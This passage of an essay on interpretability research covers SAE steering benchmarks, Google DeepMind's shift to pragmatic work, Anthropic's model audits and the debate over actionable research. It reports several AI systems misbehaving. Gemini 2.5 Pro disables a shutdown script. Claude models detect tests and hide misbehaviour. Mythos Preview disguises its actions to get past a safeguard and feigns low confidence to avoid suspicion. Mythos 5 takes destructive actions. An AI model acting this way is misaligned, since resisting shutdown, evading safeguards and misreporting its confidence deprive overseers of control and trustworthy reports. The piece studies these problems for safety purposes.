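| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting the model worked best. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came closest among the methods that alter activations, but it needs labelled examples of each concept. Methods that detected concepts well did not always steer the model well. Linear probes were among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Using labelled data to pick better SAE features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

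Christopher Potts, who defends the field's practical record, co-wrote AxBench, so it would be hard to dismiss the result as an outsider's attack. But its scope is narrower than the ranking suggests, because AxBench did not test whether steering holds up where attackers can get a model to ignore its instructions, as researchers hope it will. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the SAEs did badly partly because of poor automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

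Another problem is that many features respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. When they amplified a feature that detects the word "primary", the model eventually repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. When they amplified a feature for hair, which did affect the output, the model produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. To identify features that affect the output, Arad and colleagues amplify each feature once on a neutral prompt and check whether its associated words become more likely.

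After the researchers discarded features that failed the test, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. These scores are close to LoRA's, which are about 0.6, but only about half of what prompting achieved. Filtering accounts for only part of the gain, because the researchers' own SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. In their wider sample, a threshold ten times more lenient than the one used for these scores still removed about 60% of features, and users can't steer toward a concept that the filter has removed.

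In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a fuller reply, *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and found that steering with them often did about as well as the LoRA baseline. The paper's subtitle includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better than steering with these features.

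This shows that AxBench underrated SAE features, but not that SAEs are the better choice for someone with a particular concept in mind, since Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts for which they had found good features. Their method also needs labelled data, whereas the main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need labels. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production, and consider it more promising as a research tool for checking what a feature means.

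Unlike prompting, steering with an SAE requires finding the right features, which remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual method of picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour still misses some of the most effective ones. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) can partly predict how hard a feature will be to steer from how crowded its neighbourhood in the SAE is, but the prediction is less reliable in later layers.

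### What Google DeepMind changed

Smith and colleagues announced with their results in March 2025 that they would make fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. They thought the field had probably overinvested in SAEs, but they didn't consider them useless. They planned to turn to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

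All of those are interpretability projects. The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers article nevertheless says that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. The website version correctly says that it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering to work on specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI. The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still reconstructed activations with substantial error, and networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the results of such experiments harder to interpret. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models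 that use tools and reason at length.

Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study because they showed hints of scheming and could often detect when they were being tested. Researchers could now investigate such problems without waiting for future systems. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive in two to five years.

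The team now judges progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal it can't test yet. If the aim is to find hidden goals in future AI systems, a proxy task is to plant a secret goal in a current model and see whether researchers can find it, much like the planted-flaw exercise Amodei described. The team regretted not using more proxy tasks in 2024, when it spent months making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately and learned little about whether they were useful. Proxy tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that catches only a model stating outright that it should lie could pass every test and miss a more careful deception.

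The team also tries the simplest method first, and in its main example that method was enough. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, the kind of hidden motive that people hope interpretability will expose.

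The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and that it sometimes gave the problems priority. They confirmed this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, after which the model complied every time.

The method worked here because the conflict was visible in the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that by December 2026 visible reasoning had become a less dependable guide to what models are doing. If that continues, tools that look inside models will have less competition from methods that rely on reading the reasoning.

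### Auditing Claude for behaviour that tests miss

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published alongside that model, provides one of the best arguments for looking inside a model. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting files that showed a conflict of interest. The model misbehaved in none of them, but its responses in more than 80% included remarks that the scenario looked like a test, which made the perfect record hard to trust.

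The researchers suppressed 14 directions in the activations that they suspected of representing the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by subtracting one set of activations from another, for example those for a sentence describing a scenario as real from those for a sentence describing it as fictional. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing the most effective ones raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 8–9%. With most of the others, the rate rose to between 1% and 5% or stayed at 0%.

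Suppressing ten random SAE features with equal force produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come from arbitrary disturbance of the model. The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 attempts, and steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning, so it is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour. In a test about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose by only a few percentage points, and in one about financial crime it stayed at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without any steering. The experiment is good evidence that the perfect score was partly a product of the test, and Anthropic also took it as a sign that the new model had improved.

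Google DeepMind presents this audit as a model of pragmatic work, and points out that the best method was a simple steering vector made from one pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them, but they came close. In longer simulated conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" SAE feature was one of two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The obvious alternative to both methods is more realistic tests, and Anthropic concluded that it needed some. Google DeepMind doubts that developers can keep making tests realistic enough as models improve.

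Suppressing a feature can also backfire. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic studied episodes in which the model tried to get around restrictions on the computer it was using. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 guide to the field's methods, researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code and suppressed them, but the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using those features to recognise risky actions and hold back. An accurate label would not have warned the researchers, because it describes the concept a feature represents, not how the feature affects a decision.

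Reading the features was more informative. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an episode in which an earlier version of the model acknowledged that a safeguard had rightly blocked it, then tried to get around the safeguard by disguising what it was doing. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even when the written reasoning left the model's intentions unclear. Reading the output can't supply this kind of evidence, though the evidence depends on the features being labeled correctly.

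### Putting activations into words

By 2026 auditors also had tools that describe activations in plain English. To build them, researchers train one AI model to translate another's activations into text. In a natural language autoencoder, a second network then reconstructs the activations from that text, so training rewards descriptions that keep the relevant information. With these tools, people no longer have to interpret a long list of features themselves.

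Astral Codex Ten's guide gives an example from the Mythos Preview audit. The model came across the answers to a test, then gave a correct answer while claiming to have little confidence in it. A translation of its activations indicated that it did this because high confidence would look suspicious. The guide also warns that the translating model may guess when it can't interpret the activations, and that training a model to avoid alarming translations could teach it to hide the behaviour better.

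Some evidence also suggests that these tools can beat a baseline. In a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers asked AI agents to investigate a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with a natural language autoencoder were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the misalignment, and could do so without seeing the data that had produced it. The test covered only one planted fault and the tool's developers ran it, but it is the kind of comparison that SAEs failed in 2025.

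Anthropic continued to use such evidence in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. This finding could change the remedy, since teaching a model that an action is wrong would do little good if the model already represents it as wrong.

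### Steering in a product

Steering was also briefly part of a publicly released model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against helping people build highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, Anthropic could make the model less effective at such work by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or using a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic did not tell users when this was happening.

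TheZvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the hidden restrictions within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users objected to the secrecy, so the reversal doesn't show how well the steering vectors worked, or whether they did anything the changed prompts couldn't have done alone.

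## Whether and how to judge research by its practical use

Interpretability researchers rarely compare their tools with simpler methods, and Orgad and colleagues think this is partly because the field doesn't require it. In a position paper, they argue that interpretability lacks agreed criteria for practical success more than it lacks methods. They want researchers to judge work by its actionability as well as by how well it explains a model.

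### Why findings go unused

A conference may accept an interpretability paper because its method is new, even if nobody has used the method for anything. Reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Other branches of machine learning have the same bias, but their new methods also have to improve scores on established benchmarks, and interpretability has no agreed equivalent. These benchmarks give researchers quick feedback, and over time they have moved those branches from toy problems to realistic ones.

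The experiments are often too simple. Many mechanistic studies examine how a language model predicts a single word, but people use these models to write whole answers. Small models and artificial tasks are easier to control, but the findings may not carry over to realistic models and tasks. Many papers also leave out comparisons with other approaches, or don't check whether a result holds in other models and datasets.

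Even when a method works, outsiders may be unable to use it. They need to understand a model's internals and learn specialised software. Most methods also require access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private for their most powerful models. Orgad and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers don't prioritise practical use, methods go untested, and the few that people adopt generate little feedback.

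They offer no figures on how often conferences turn down applied work, so it is hard to tell how much the incentives matter. A lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team had plenty of expertise and access to weights, and its SAE probes still lost to an ordinary linear probe. But limited access probably explains why the audits of Claude, among the best practical uses so far, came from the company that owns the model.

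One attendee of the 2025 workshop thought its discussions had paid too little attention to another shortage, of experts in the fields where people would use the tools. In one well-known case, a readable statistical model of hospital data rated asthma patients as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. It takes medical knowledge to see that this is a correlation and asthma doesn't protect anyone. In the workshop's final talk, Eric Wong, a co-author of the position paper, presented work with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, on subjects that included simulated universes and videos of gallbladder surgery. The attendee thought other researchers would need similar partners to find new uses. If so, teaching doctors to use interpretability software would not be enough, because the researchers also lack medical knowledge.

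Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analyzed recent conference papers and surveyed practitioners for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They say people often generate explanations and then discard them. Like Orgad and colleagues, they blame unclear problems and vague evaluation, but they also point out that researchers haven't worked out how to build explanations into systems where people act on them and feed the results back. Better criteria for papers would not fix this last problem. For example, a hospital could receive an accurate explanation of a model's error and still have no way to get the model corrected.

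### What counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that people make because of the insight and would not have made otherwise. Fixing a fault therefore doesn't count if the developer would have made the same fix after reading the model's outputs.

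The paper describes actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for carrying it out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful, from none to systematic tests showing benefits outside interpretability.

The 2022 study of how a small model identifies indirect objects is low on both scales, though later research on circuits built on it. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is high on both. A study that taught grandmasters new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, is also high on both. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to the position paper, most existing work is low on both.

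Some of the paper's evidence for the value of such work is weaker. One of its examples of better deployment decisions is a system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost by choosing which model should answer each question. According to an appendix, the system used a separate scoring function instead of interpretability techniques. The example shows that knowing when a model is likely to be wrong would be valuable, but not that looking inside the model is a good way to find out.

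### Criteria for different kinds of action

Orgad and colleagues propose different criteria depending on what the action is meant to change. For actions that change a model's outputs, such as steering it or editing its weights, they list four:

- **Comparative utility.** The method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Comparing interpretability methods only with each other is "grading on a curve".
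- **Faithfulness.** Changing the parts named in an explanation should have the predicted effect. If researchers claim to have found the part of a model that compares items when it sorts a list, they should be able to make it swap two chosen items.
- **Generalisation.** The finding should hold in other settings, and ideally in other models, without researchers having to rediscover it each time.
- **Specificity.** The change should leave unrelated behaviour alone. Altering a neuron that controls the tone of a review should not alter the facts in it.

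For decisions about deployment and use, the main test is whether explanations help people do their work better, for example by helping a doctor decide when to overrule a model. Testing this usually requires experiments with human participants, and earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help. People also have to understand an explanation, which accuracy doesn't guarantee. And it has to be stable, since a doctor has little reason to trust an explanation that changes after a trivial change to the input.

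In policy, interpretability is useful if it gives regulators and safety teams more options. It might support an audit, or make monitoring cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment. Non-experts must also be able to understand the results. The hardest use would be verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which Orgad and colleagues call largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public. This fits the earlier point that ruling out a hidden goal requires accounting for the whole model.

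*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* ends with a checklist for researchers. They should choose a specific problem, decide who will act on the findings, propose an action, carry it out themselves where possible, test it on large models and realistic data, and then apply the criteria above. In the paper's example of a specific problem, a team could ask why a model hallucinates on medical questions, and whether the explanation can be used to make it hallucinate less, instead of setting out to "analyze attention patterns".

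### Scoring two uses of sparse autoencoders

Two uses of SAEs from the studies by Smith and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues show how the criteria work in practice.

| | Detecting harmful requests | Finding flaws in datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Flag requests with a probe on about 20 SAE features | Correct the flaws that a feature exposes |
| Concreteness | High | High |
| Validation | Thorough tests, no advantage | Real flaws found, benefit of correcting them less clear |
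| Better than the baseline? | No | Partly |
| Generalises? | Poorly, on unfamiliar requests | Worked on two very different datasets |
| Useful to its audience? | Less accurate than the alternative | Yes, because the features come with descriptions |

The harmful-intent probe is hard to place on the validation scale, which runs from untested ideas to ideas with evidence of benefit. Smith and colleagues tested the probe carefully and found that it was worse than the alternative. Giving it the same low score as an untested idea would hide that result, which is the most useful part of the study.

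The score for finding flaws depends on what people would have done without the SAE. Smith and colleagues corrected their data after an SAE feature exposed the question marks. But an ordinary probe also led Kantamneni and colleagues to the wrong labels in their grammar dataset. The SAE therefore gets some credit for making the work easier, but probably not for the decision to check the labels. A higher validation score would require measuring how much a classifier improves when trained on the corrected data.

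### Useful for what?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wants practical results, but for a narrower purpose. It tries to solve problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Orgad and colleagues count safety, better performance and anything that helps a model's users as practical benefits.

The two standards lead to different judgments of the harmful-intent study. Google DeepMind's team expects most findings about today's models to matter less than learning which methods work, because future models will be different. A clear failure is valuable by that standard, and this one helped persuade the team to give SAEs a lower priority. But that decision was about interpretability research, so it does not count as an action under Orgad and colleagues' definition.

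Researchers also disagree about whether improving a model's performance counts as a success. Induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a state-space model, and of the two models Potts mentions. Orgad and colleagues count this as a success, but some safety researchers see such improvements as a drawback, because findings that make AI more capable could also make it more dangerous. The same objection applies to much of Potts's list of improvements.

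Fazl Barez, another co-author of the position paper, values both practical use and human control. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), an explanation succeeds if experts in the relevant field can use it to find a model's errors and automated tools can then edit the model to fix them. This test is stricter than checking whether a score improved, because a person has to understand the error first.

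### The defence of curiosity

At the 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, someone asked the panel how to make the research more interesting to outsiders, who often doubt that it is useful. One panellist joked that researchers didn't need to convince anyone, and that people who did not believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted that the question was more complicated. Many researchers evidently had some sympathy for understanding as an end in itself, even at an event devoted to practical use.

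David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, defended that view in a talk at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, which he published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). The organisers had asked for his opinion of Google DeepMind's change of direction. Bau described three aims of interpretability. The first is to catch models whose outputs differ from what they represent internally, much as a lie detector would. The second, which Bau considers the most important, is to help people keep learning and understanding in a world full of capable AI, for example by teaching them things that only an AI has discovered, as the chess study did. The third is to investigate old questions about the nature of thought and meaning by experiment, which is now possible because AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and one they can take apart.

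Bau compared the field to glassmaking in Venice. By 1600, Venetian craftsmen were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass, and the following year Galileo built his own and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, which had no military use, and found moons around Jupiter. These observations supported the idea that the Earth is a planet orbiting the Sun.

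A reader objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time for years and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the essay, adding that he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". The concession weakens the contrast with practical research, because Galileo had a question and could recognise an answer, even though he had no product in mind. He also depended on a tool that craftsmen had developed for customers.

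A commenter under Google DeepMind's post argued more generally that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all before developing them, and they might have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would produce practical results within ten years. In an earlier debate, another commenter objected to judging interpretability by whether it beats baselines at practical tasks, because by that measure Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

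These examples show that a test of immediate usefulness would have rejected some great science. They can't show how often curiosity leads to such results, because we rarely hear about the scientists whose curiosity led nowhere. Newton also had no deadline, whereas Amodei fears that AI will advance faster than interpretability. His fear is a reason to value results that come soon, even for someone who thinks open-ended research would achieve more in the long run.

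### How much exploration, and for how long

Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks that part of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. They think the field already does too much of it relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably pick something more practical. They base this on their impression of the field and admit that such things are hard to judge. The applause at the workshop is consistent with their impression, but it is weak evidence.

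They also suggest a time limit. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then try to show that their findings make something possible on a proxy task. They can choose the task afterwards, so they don't need to predict their discoveries. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of model, gets longer. The limit is meant to make people decide consciously whether to continue, but two weeks would be very little time for a question like Galileo's.

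The best practical result so far, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, gives some support to both sides. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which produced it, usually begins with an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful and attributes this partly to good judgement about what to explore, which it doesn't expect every researcher to have. Research can therefore be judged by its practical use even if researchers don't choose every step with that use in mind.

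Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They call exploratory work essential, and want actionability to be one common criterion, but not a requirement for every paper. They also argue that practical tests are good for science, because a finding that works in the real world is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. This is a good argument even for people who care only about understanding. The convincing pattern in BERT, for instance, disappeared when researchers looked at other data.

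A field can balance exploratory and applied research, but a reviewer judges one paper at a time, and a purely exploratory paper will score badly on most of the checklist. If many reviewers adopt the checklist, exploratory work could become hard to publish even though none of them wants that. Conferences could avoid this by asking authors to state whether their contribution is exploratory or applied, and using the practical criteria only for the applied ones.

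### When the measure replaces the goal

Another objection is that measuring usefulness can distort research. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. Even the planted-flaw exercise, a well-known test in which researchers looked for a model's hidden goal, has this weakness. They had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. Google DeepMind's team admires the exercise but doubts that such methods would find a hidden goal that nobody had planted.

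The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own tests. They should ask how a method could succeed at a task without serving the real goal, try the task on different data, and replace it if it no longer tracks that goal. Before they start, they should also ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress. This advice is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that a test is misleading. When the real goal is to understand future AI systems, researchers may not learn this until those systems exist.

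*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that practical tests also lead researchers to neglect understanding. Interpretability research can be judged by what people learn about a model or by whether they can improve a chosen result. The second is easier to assess, so it ends up deciding which projects continue. Interpretability projects then have to compete with methods that don't require the extra work of dealing with a model's internals, and the projects that survive may not be the ones that explain the most.

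The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in plain English. Its descriptions have serious faults as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a given description, and the tool may describe things that aren't there. But AI agents that used it were better than the baselines at finding the cause of a planted misalignment, so the post goes too far in suggesting that the tool may fail at both understanding and safety. It may be a useful source of hypotheses that people have to check in other ways.

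Google DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this objection. Its post announcing the change of direction, which the forum post criticises, argued that a practical test can measure understanding directly. Researchers can use their explanation to predict what will happen if they change something, and then check. Gao and colleagues did this when they predicted from a circuit that their model would close too few brackets in a long list. The prediction could have been wrong, so it tested their explanation without having to beat prompting. Tests like this give researchers a way to measure understanding, but they would count for little under Orgad and colleagues' definition until someone used the results to build a better model or make a decision about an existing one.

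### The debate in 2026

The organisers of the actionability workshop scheduled a second one for 9 October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models. All seven co-wrote the position paper, but the stated aims of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) are close to the previous year's. They include concrete improvements in alignment, robustness and real-world applications, and work on why these are difficult to achieve, but don't mention the criteria of concreteness and validation or the checklist. Reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions to the first workshop as insufficiently actionable. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for 2026, so it is hard to say whether submissions have become more practical.

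Other researchers have organised workshops around the disagreement. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for an ICML 2026 event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned a programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The previous workshop in that series drew more than 600 people. Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) are due to hold a NeurIPS workshop on 11 December, *Interpretability as a Science*, on building rigorous foundations for understanding language models.
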